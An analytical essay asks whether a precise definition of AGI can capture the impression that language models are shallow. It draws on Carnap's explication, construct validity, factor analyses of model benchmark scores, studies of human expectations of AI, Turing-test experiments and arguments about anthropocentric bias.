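# Can a precise definition of AGI capture the impression that language models are shallow compared to humans?

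## What people mean by "shallow", and what a definition would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of competence that a person has. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. This became hard to ignore in September 2026, when the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both announced that AGI had arrived. Many people who use the best current systems every day disagree, but find it hard to explain why. They see brilliant work on particular tasks, yet the system behind it seems shallower than a person. A precise definition might help them if it specified what is missing and how to check for it. There may also be nothing in particular missing, or several unrelated things.

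### Language models in training and in use

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, a model calculates the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. It does this with a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how strongly each step affects the next. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion of them. According to *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the limits of these systems, a training program sets the weights by giving the network a passage with the last word missing, comparing the network's probabilities with the actual word, and adjusting the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", a good model gives "deserved" a high probability and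 "grapes" a tiny one. Developers repeat this procedure on as many web pages, books and video transcripts as they can collect.

A model trained only to predict words continues the text it is given. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on conversations, instructions, code and mathematics. They also pay people to pick the better of several answers, and use those choices to train the model to give answers like the preferred ones.

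Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed. To answer a question, the network produces a word, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Anything the model picks up from a user exists only in that text and disappears with it unless the surrounding software saves notes and feeds them back in later. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that this kind of note-keeping "just goes unreasonably far", and he regards whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad as a detail. He may be right, but some complaints about shallowness start from the fact that people learn while they work and a model without its notes does not.

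### The impression

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. But in an online supplement, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), they write that ChatGPT "feels generally dumber in some deep sense than a human", and that its poor memory for past events is not the only reason. They guess that this is because GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had memorised a far greater volume of "shallower patterns" than a child would use, whereas the child relies on "deeper mental gears". They allow that the child's results are sometimes worse. Their complaint is therefore about how a task is done as well as the results, since a child who does badly at a task may still be doing it in the deeper way.

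A companion page, *The Shallowness of Current AIs* (2025), lists four places to look:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, went round in loops in a simple Pokémon game.
- KataGo, a Go program of championship strength, fell to a predictable series of moves that would not have fooled an amateur.
- Models that accept images struggled with clock faces and calendars that most American fourth-graders can handle.
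- Models gave the famous trick answer to a riddle about a doctor after someone had reworded it so that no trick remained.

The same page mentions that AI systems had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it describes specific failures rather than general stupidity. These failures do not obviously share a cause. One involves a long task, another a hostile opponent, another eyesight, and another habit. One of the systems, KataGo, is not a language model.

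In a 2025 newsletter post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, described them as having "broad, shallow intelligence". He calls them broad because they can attempt many kinds of problem, and shallow because their answers, though worded appropriately, are rarely trustworthy. A system given a puzzle about ferrying things across a river should reason about boats, rivers and people, but Marcus thinks the models work by analogy to the wording of similar puzzles. He also cites the AI researcher Abhijit Mahabal's remark that a model can sound deep by reproducing someone's deep analysis from the internet. Marcus says the models are unreliable, fail in novel circumstances and don't check their own work. He treats these as one deficiency, though they may be separate.

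Marcus wants systems that are deeper "in principled ways" and doubts that slightly improved versions of the same models will get there. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a little more scale might be enough, and say they do not know how long the shallowness will last. They all report the same impression despite these different forecasts, which is some evidence that the impression does not come from the forecasts. The evidence is weak, because in 2025 people were widely sharing the same kind of embarrassing example.

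Those examples are now old, and the impression has changed but not gone away. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model newer than those above. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" AGI and also "Jagged AGI". In AI, "jagged" describes abilities that are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. He writes that the jaggedness is no longer a matter of simple errors or invented facts, "which makes it harder to describe".

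His examples support this. He had the model rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and his checks found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Once Mollick complained, the model fixed each problem in minutes, but it found none of them itself. He says it is sometimes hard to tell whether such problems come from a weakness of the model, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted. He also had it write an original research paper, which grew to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

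The impression that language models are shallow has outlasted its original examples, such as the clock faces and riddles. This may be because the impression was always about something those examples showed only indirectly, or because people who expect a machine to be shallow keep finding new places to see it. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a stated criterion, meaning a property and a way to test for it.

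### Where the term AGI came from

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), traces the term "AGI" to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that could be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and is one of the paper's authors, came up with the term independently in 2001. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title of a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. In the book, an AGI has some self-understanding and self-control, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built.

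Gubrud's definition requires a machine that can take over human functions, while Goertzel and Pennachin's requires one that can learn. A system could do either without the other, at least for a while, and much of the later disagreement stems from that. Goertzel firmly favoured learning. When Marcus remarked in 2025 that nobody who had helped coin the term thought AGI was here yet, Goertzel agreed. He wrote that the founders had meant "a human-like ability to generalize from experience to very different situations", and that no system centred on a language model that he had seen came remotely close.

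The early users of the term "AGI" were outsiders. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" for talking about real thinking machines. The word "general" was a protest against a field that had settled for programs that each had one skill.

OpenAI then gave the term an economic meaning. Its charter, as quoted in the newspaper Business Standard, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves out learning and how the system does the work. Ten thousand narrow programs under a competent dispatcher would qualify if they covered enough of the economy. That may be the right definition for a company that wants to plan for the effects of its product, but it doesn't obviously capture what Yudkowsky, Marcus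 or Mollick find lacking in a chatbot.

Musser describes a further drift in which "general" has become fused with "superhuman". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objects that these are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig had already argued that AGI had arrived, because models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the field, sees the same models as systems that must train on the whole internet to do what a more compact learner would do after far less reading. The two men hardly disagree about the facts, but Agüera y Arcas uses "general" to mean that people can ask for an open-ended range of things, while Bach means something about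 how little it should take to learn them.

Marcus quotes a working rule that François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, suggested in 2025. Under this rule, AGI is here once it is no longer easy to think of problems that regular people can solve without prior training but AI models cannot. Legg said he had been using nearly the same rule, limited to cognitive problems, inside DeepMind for at least ten years, and that AI did not yet meet it. The rule is attractive because it names no particular test, so nobody can prepare for it, but it doesn't explain why models fail on the remaining problems.

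### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). "I think we're there," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which Brockman concedes that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He told Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's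 AGI threshold". Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials. Days before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" at best (Formosa Deportiva, *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*).

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was blunter. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported his declaration on 8 September. The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* adds that Huang's post on X said Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems and promised 400,000 more processors. He had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, according to Business Standard. Readers may discount the announcement because Huang sells the hardware, but the larger problem is that it contains nothing they could check.

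The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, made the same complaint about both men on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. It then compares Astra's results with the tests proposed since Turing's imitation game. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed one made up of ten very different tasks, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra scored very high on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, but the organisation behind that test warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI. The Society also distinguishes Astra from a stronger unreleased OpenAI model, since what OpenAI's systems can do together is not evidence of what Astra can do. OpenAI says the unreleased model produced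 a proposed proof of a famous problem about fluid flow.

OpenAI's own definition may not settle the matter, because there seem to be two. Constantin reports that one defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, while the other requires systems to outperform humans at most paid work. For paid work, Business Standard gives the company's figures as 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These figures may be impressive, but showing that a system outperforms humans also requires human scores for comparison.

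The question has remained open since then. Musser concluded on 17 September that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, but that by others the systems still lack essential faculties. Mollick later took AGI to mean an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work one can do on a computer, and judged that a newer model "almost" qualified.

### Replacing a vague concept with a better one

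One response is to drop the term, as Yudkowsky and Soares mostly do. Another is to repair it, and philosophers have a fairly clear account of what a good repair looks like. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap called this explication, which means replacing a vague concept from ordinary or early scientific talk with an exact one. In his example, people once counted whales as fish because whales live in the sea. Zoologists then introduced a narrower concept, roughly that of a cold-blooded animal with gills, which excludes whales. The new concept was an improvement because it supports far more true generalizations, not because people had been wrong about what "fish" meant.

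Carnap set four requirements for a new concept that replaces a vaguer one. It should be similar enough to the old concept to apply in most of the same cases, though not necessarily all. For example, the zoological concept of fish excludes whales, which people once called fish. The new concept should also be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that it figures in many general statements, which are laws if the subject is empirical. And it should be as simple as the other requirements allow. Carnap also wanted people to clarify informally which meaning of the old word they had in mind before they defined the new concept. A chemist explicating "salt", for instance, should first say whether the word means table salt or the whole chemical class. Otherwise, two people may offer rival definitions of different things.

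OpenAI's charter definition is less exact than it looks, because "most" economically valuable work could mean most jobs, most working hours or most wages, and the three would put the threshold in different years. Fruitfulness is the harder requirement, and people arguing about AGI seldom raise it. A fruitful definition would let us predict things about a qualifying system that we could not have predicted from its test scores. In people, one kind of skill often predicts others like it, as The Yale Review notes, and this is much of what makes it useful to call someone "intelligent". That inference keeps failing for language models. A definition that adds up scores from many tests could meet the requirements of similarity, exactness and simplicity without helping us predict how a system will do on the next task.

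P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept changes the subject, because someone puzzled by the old concept gets an answer about a new one. The objection has some force here. Suppose a model meets the best definition anyone can devise, but experienced users still find it shallow. They could revise the definition, or they could decide that their impression was mistaken, as people eventually did about whales being fish. Carnap's requirements don't automatically settle which to do, but they imply that users should check whether the distinction they feel predicts anything about how the model behaves. If it does, the definition has left something out.

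### Whether a test measures what it claims to measure

An exact definition can still come with a bad test. Psychologists met this problem long ago because they cannot measure anxiety or intelligence directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the standard account of what they called construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Without a direct measure for comparison, researchers have to check whether the scores behave as the property should. The scores should agree with other tests of the same property, rise when it rises, and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes.

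Language models' test scores are often misleading, and The Yale Review describes several reasons. The training data may contain the test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021 and much worse on later ones, which is strong evidence that the earlier problems were in its training data. A system may also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions as harmless or cancerous was highly accurate, but researchers found that it was more likely to answer "cancerous" if the picture included a ruler, because doctors tend to put rulers beside the lesions that worry them. Tests designed for people also rely on assumptions that may not hold for language models. The bar examination is a useful test of future lawyers partly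 because they have not memorised a large part of the internet.

A person's high examination score is evidence of other abilities, such as explaining the answer, applying it to a client, and noticing when it does not fit. We infer these abilities without thinking. When a model has the score but lacks some of them, we are disappointed and naturally call it "shallow", but it is our inference from the score that has failed.

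Burnell and colleagues count construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in any measurement of AGI. They recommend keeping test questions private, having outsiders check the results, testing each ability in several formats, and giving people the same tests under the same conditions. These precautions are sensible and should make contamination in particular much rarer, but they don't determine which property to test for.

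### Three demands on a definition

Put Carnap's requirements together with construct validity, and a definition of AGI that hopes to capture the impression has to meet three demands.

A definition must count ordinary people as general, and several don't. One requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which nobody does, since most of us are competent at only one or two jobs. Mollick's requires matching most experts at most intellectual tasks, which nobody does either. Defenders of these definitions can fairly answer that they were meant to mark a milestone for machines, not to describe people. But then the milestone is not the thing that people have and chatbots are supposed to lack. A system's failure to reach it isn't evidence that the system is shallow, just as we don't call a bricklayer shallow for not reaching it. Chollet's rule does meet this requirement, because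 it uses regular people as its standard.

A definition must also exclude the systems that people judge shallow, and for the same reason that people judge them shallow. One test on the AGI Society's list, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. ChatGPT fails because it has no hands, but giving it hands wouldn't change anyone's impression that it is shallow. The requirement also applies only to the systems people were judging in 2025, which were GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and their contemporaries. A definition should exclude those systems if the judgments were right. People dispute whether Astra or Fable 5.2 is shallow, so a definition has to leave that question open. The judgments may have been wrong even in 2025, as Agüera y Arcas would presumably say. In that case no definition could honestly meet this requirement, and the right response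 would be to explain where the impression came from.

The definition must also still distinguish general systems from shallow ones after developers train for its test, which they certainly will, since a high score on a famous test helps sell a model. Scores can rise as long as generality rises with them. Someone who practises hard for a driving test generally ends up able to drive, and training for a test of generality would be fine if it produced a general system. Chess did not meet this requirement. People once took skill at chess as a mark of real thought, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing else.

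Critics of AI who reject a test after a machine passes it are accused of moving the goalposts, and sometimes they are. Musser recalls that for decades the field redrew the line between machine and human after each advance, apparently to keep the two apart. But a critic can fairly reject a test by saying, preferably in advance, what else should come with the property being tested, and then showing that the machine lacks it. People who dismissed chess as a test could point to everything Deep Blue was unable to do. Someone who can say only that the new model still feels shallow hasn't yet identified what it lacks.

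### Several complaints under one word

As with Carnap's example of salt, we still have to ask which meaning people intend. They use "shallow" for at least five complaints, which are easy to confuse because all five could be made about the models of 2025.

Some people mean that a model's abilities are uneven. For example, it can win medals in mathematics but cannot read a clock. We can check this by comparing the model's scores on many separate abilities with people's scores. But unevenness can hardly be the whole complaint, because people's abilities are uneven too, and a brilliant mathematician may be very bad at recognizing faces.

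Others mean that a model solves a problem and then fails on a slightly different one that anybody who understood the original could easily solve. The doctor riddle is an example, and so is KataGo. KataGo also shows that this complaint is independent of unevenness, because a program that only plays Go can't be uneven across abilities, yet it still failed in a situation that an amateur would have handled.

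Bach's complaint is about how efficiently models learn. A model might be even and robust across everything it has learned and still need a huge number of examples to learn something new that a person could learn in an afternoon. A test of this has to use tasks that are new to the system and measure how much practice it needs to reach a given score.

Some people also complain that a model can't remember what it has found out, as when the Pokémon player goes round in circles. This may make it hard for the model to do a job, but "shallow" seems the wrong word for this problem. Someone with severe amnesia may be unable to hold down a job and still reason well within a conversation, and few of us would call that person shallow. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently see it similarly, since they set memory aside before saying that ChatGPT seems dumber in some deep sense.

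Mollick's 182-page paper does not fit neatly under any of these. One could count it as unevenness, by treating taste and self-criticism as abilities like any others in which the model is weak, or connect it with Marcus's charge that models do not check their own work. A list based on the failures of 2025 may not cover those of 2026.

The last complaint, about "mental gears", is that a model assembles its answers from stored patterns where a person would work them out. Unlike the others, it concerns how the model reaches its answers, so it could be true even of a model whose answers were all correct. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system accomplishes and ignore how, which lets them compare machines of any design with people. A definition like theirs can capture this complaint only if stored patterns and real reasoning eventually produce different answers.

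## Where the impression comes from, and whether it is reliable

People who call a model shallow may only be disappointed that it lacks the other abilities they inferred from its best results. They learned to make that inference from dealing with other people, for whom it mostly works. If it doesn't work for models, part of the impression comes from people's expectations, and a definition of AGI shouldn't try to capture that part.

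### Why one strong result says so much about a person

An interviewer who hears an applicant explain a difficult proof will assume that the applicant can also read a timetable and write a clear email. This is partly because people find tasks hard in roughly the same order. Someone who knows calculus can almost always do long division, because they had to learn it first. The interviewer also expects competence at things that have little to do with mathematics, and that expectation has some statistical support.

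In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise in perfect step, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between a wide range of human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Researchers have found the same pattern in orangutans, dogs and deer.

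Correlations of this size are useful but leave many exceptions. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, here between a fifth and a quarter. So an interviewer who assumes that one good proof guarantees all-round ability is overconfident even when the candidate is human.

### How factor analysis extracts a general factor

Spearman explained the correlations by a single underlying quantity, which he called g, for general intelligence. Factor analysis, the statistical method used to estimate g, assigns each test a loading, which measures how closely scores on that test follow g. It sets the loadings so that the product of any two is as close as possible to the correlation between those two tests.

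The table below does this for four of the tests that Ilić and Gignac used. The correlations come from 591 language models rather than from people, but the arithmetic is the same. The last column gives the loadings that fit these four tests best.

| | Word problems | Mathematical knowledge | European history | Ambiguous sentences | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
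| Mathematical knowledge | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| European history | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous sentences | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.87 |

If one factor explained all the correlations, word problems and European history would correlate at 0.81 × 0.91, or about 0.74. The actual correlation is 0.68, which is fairly close. The two mathematical tests correlate at 0.80 rather than the predicted 0.73, and the two reading tests at 0.86 rather than 0.79. So each pair has a little in common beyond the general factor, and analysts often add smaller "group" factors to account for this. The general factor accounts for about 76% of all the variation here, which is the average of the four squared loadings. In large batteries of human tests, it usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

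None of this shows what g is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes g as a statistical summary, which hardly anyone disputes, from g as a single mental capacity that causes the correlations. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations would also appear without such a capacity if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities. The interviewer can use the correlations to make predictions without knowing what causes them, provided that the applicant comes from the population in which psychologists measured them.

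### The same method applied to models

Ilić and Gignac first posted their paper in 2023 and later ran the analysis on scores downloaded in March 2024. They started with 3,862 models on a public site and removed near-copies, which left 591. They then correlated the models' scores on twelve tests of reading, factual knowledge, mathematics and everyday reasoning. All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. By this measure, models have a stronger general factor than people do.

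Part of the difference comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them thousands of questions. This produces very stable scores, which correlate more strongly. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the shorter tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their battery was also narrow, with nothing on spatial ability or short-term memory. They note, however, that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60.

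The choice of models probably matters more. They varied enormously in size, and the number of weights in a model correlated at 0.54 with its score on the general factor. Scores on a dozen tests given to children aged five to sixteen would also be very highly correlated, because older children are better at nearly everything. Half the models had fewer than about 7 billion weights, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, so the results describe small models best.

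Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes over time. He collected published scores on 14 tests for 39 well-known models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Companies report scores so unevenly that 58% of the cells in his table are empty, but 19 models had scores on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Using principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, he found that one component explained 90% of the variation.

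Much of the variation that the component explains comes from release date, since later models are better at everything. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each test. When Krakauer removed this trend, the share explained by the component fell from 90% to 77%. He then compared models released around the same time. The component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. He attributes this second fall to developers beginning to specialise, after a period when they had all been building larger networks and training them on more data.

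This may be right, but each of those periods contains only seven models, and a different seven could have shown a different trend. A further drop to 64% after September 2024 is based on four models and four tests, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to check for significance. A more reliable result is that one component passed his significance test in every group of models large enough to check, while a second never did.

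Krakauer also reports that most of the correlations are negative after he subtracts the general component, and he infers that models gain one ability at the expense of another. That inference is weak, because when five tests share a component about equally, subtracting it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the models are like, and his average is −0.24. The few positive correlations that remain are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

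### Why a general factor does not make a model general

Suppose three models score 20%, 30% and 40% at reading clocks, and 70%, 80% and 90% at competition mathematics. The two tests correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the variation between models. Yet each model is fifty points worse at clocks than at mathematics, which is the sort of gap that makes users call a model shallow. Correlations don't measure gaps between one model's abilities, because they depend only on how models differ from one another.

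If all three models had scored zero on clocks, there would have been no variation to correlate, and the analysts would have had to drop the test. Factor analysis therefore cannot detect a weakness that every model shares, which is the kind the critics allege. Scores also vary too little at the top of the scale, and Krakauer treats a test as useless for this purpose once the leading models all score above 90%.

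Ilić and Gignac caution that finding a general factor among models doesn't imply that any of them has reached a human level, since such a factor appears among people at every level of ability. Gignac had earlier proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to name the pattern of correlations itself. AGI would then be a property of a population of models, and even a very weak model could belong to that population. In their joint paper, they preferred "artificial general ability" and left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill acquired from training.

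A population of models also differs from a population of people. Developers design each model to improve on the last, train them on much of the same text, and know which tests the public will look at. Any of these would raise scores on different tests together without giving the models the kind of common capacity Spearman proposed.

Because scores correlate across models, a model that beats its rivals at mathematics will probably beat them at history too. The Yale Review denies that one kind of skill predicts similar skills in AI, but that claim compares models with people, not with other models. A model can lead its rivals on every test and still fail at things that any person with its best scores would find trivial. The user mistakenly infers that a model which is better than other models at mathematics is as good as a mathematician at everything a mathematician can do. The correlations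 across models don't support that inference, and neither do the correlations across people, which don't apply to models.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this mistake in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed each person how a model had answered another question and asked for a new estimate. They gathered 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and moral reasoning.

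For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate at all. They saw no reason why an answer about a television comedy should bear on arithmetic. When people did change their estimate, they did so in regular ways, and a small program that Vafa and colleagues trained on the judgements could predict fairly well which pairs would have an effect. The program predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time on average) than after a right one (32%).

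This asymmetry could explain much of the impression of shallowness. In one of the researchers' examples, a correct answer to an easy question about colour hardly affects whether people expect a correct answer to a difficult question about chemistry, but a wrong answer makes them doubt it. That is sensible with people, because a person who can't do easy things usually can't do hard ones. When a model wins an Olympiad medal but misreads a clock, the same habit leads users to discount the medal. They may then decide that the model never really had the mathematical ability, although misreading a clock is little evidence of that.

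Vafa and colleagues also measured how well people's expectations matched what eight models could do. GPT-4, the strongest, matched best when people were willing to rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong. When people demanded 99% confidence, it came last. The ranking at that level means little, since all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, but GPT-4 had clearly lost its lead. The researchers use two imaginary models to explain how this can happen. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second is more capable, but its user may reasonably infer that it can do all of mathematics and give it single-variable problems. That user can then end up with more errors than the first model's user, who doesn't give it those problems.

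The study has relevant limits. The participants judged unnamed, hypothetical models, saw only one answer each time, and had no chance to get used to a system over months. The researchers also pooled the responses, so they could not say how much expectations vary between people.

Other papers also report that people apply their expectations of humans to machines. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, and still expect this after seeing evidence against it. In an experiment described in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's. *Position* (2024), a paper against unscientific claims about AGI, uses psychological research to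 explain this tendency: we reason about unfamiliar agents from what we know of ourselves and other people, because that knowledge comes to mind most easily. It adds that AI experts are subject to the same tendency.

So a good part of the surprise comes from the user. But users would not keep being surprised if models failed at the same things people do. The studies suggest that "shallow" often means "unlike a person whose best work is equally good". That difference is real, but it may not be a difference in depth.

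### Judging without knowing who the author is

We can check the impression much as we would check a test, by asking whether different judges find the same models shallow and whether they would still do so if they weren't told that a machine had produced the work.

The survey by Vafa and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that people's judgements agree. Their program predicted how people changed their minds, which it could not have done if everyone generalised in their own way. But they scored it against the majority view of at least eight people on each pair, which hides disagreement within the group. Even if people did agree, that would not show the impression is reliable, because judges who share a habit also share its errors.

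Marcus, Mollick, and Yudkowsky and Soares all knew they were judging a machine, which may have affected their impressions. Mollick found his model's first literature course accurate but joyless. Plenty of professors have taught courses like that, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A reader who saw the same syllabus under a professor's name might only have found it dull.

The best-known way to hide the label is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each judge talked to both partners side by side for five minutes and then chose the human. Random guessing would pick the machine half the time. Over 1,023 games, the results were:

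| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, therefore seemed more human to the judges than the humans did. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect on accuracy across the two groups. This is a reason to doubt that the impression is reliable just because experienced users share it.

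The persona accounts for much of the result. The model played a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes in slang, skips full stops, mostly answers in fewer than five words, and doesn't know much about the world. Judges commonly based their choices on writing style, the flow of the conversation, or a feeling they couldn't explain. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Not knowing something was one of the more accurate reasons judges gave for calling a partner human, so a model could do better in this game by hiding what it knew.

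Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures resemblance to people rather than intelligence. Their experiment does show that whatever people mean by "shallow" isn't visible in five minutes of small talk, so a judge who claims to sense it in casual conversation is probably responding to tone. But the users quoted earlier complained about long games, riddles, research papers and whole courses. The experiment included none of these, so even a perfect imitation of a person in that test wouldn't answer their complaints.

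An experiment to test whether the impression depends on knowing who wrote a piece would need demanding work by both people and models, with the names removed and the prose edited into one style. Judges would rate each piece for depth. If they agreed with one another and rated the models' work as shallower, the impression would hold even without the names. If they found the same faults in the human work, much of the impression would have come from knowing that a model wrote the piece.

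### The charge of human-centred bias

Some philosophers think the standard itself is unfair. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers worry far more about anthropomorphism, crediting machines with human qualities they lack, than about the opposite error of holding machines to human standards without a reason and refusing to recognise a competence that differs from ours. Psychologists accept that a student who knows the material can fail an exam out of nerves. People who study models seldom make the same allowance for a bad score, though they readily say that a good score may not reflect real competence.

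Millière and Rathkopf give several cases in which the way language models were tested made them look less capable than they were. In one study, people handled sentences with nested clauses better than models did, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better. In another case, models seemed poor at grammar when asked which of two sentences was better, but they often assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so their trouble was more with answering the question than with the grammar.

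A model may also fail because it does too little computation before answering. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks into mason jars, where someone had to get larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few steps of internal calculation, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when given more steps. Someone who saw only the first answer would have thought the model lacked common sense.

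This part of the charge weakens some of the evidence for shallowness more than the rest. A model that can't read a clock may process images poorly but reason perfectly well about time. The model that played Pokémon may have been held back by the software that kept its notes. KataGo's defeats are harder to explain away, because Go is the one game it was built to play.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for another error, the assumption that a model lacks real competence, however well it performs, if it reaches the right answers by an unfamiliar route. They argue that a network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if its method differs from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about "deeper mental gears" makes the same error if a child's gears count as deeper only because they are a child's. To avoid it, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to name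 something that the gears make possible and the stored patterns do not.

Defenders of the human standard can answer that we have no other, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point and object only to turning every feature of the human case into a requirement. A definition that requires a brain, for instance, rules out every machine without any experiment.

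### Whether a biased judgement can still be right

A biased judgement can still be right. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy can still show that someone has gained weight. Comparisons remain reliable when the bias is the same for everything being compared. If people mark down anything they believe a machine wrote, they can still fairly judge one model to be shallower than another, as long as they don't know which is newer or more expensive. But the common complaint is that models are shallower than people, and that judgement is doubtful because the bias counts against only the models.

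Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness suggests a way to defend the impression. Suppose users rate several systems for depth after working with them for a few hours, and the systems are then tested on tasks the users have never seen. If the systems with low ratings fail more often than their ordinary test scores predict, the users have noticed something the scores did not measure, even if they were also prejudiced. If the ratings do not improve the predictions, the impression reflects at most the systems' style.

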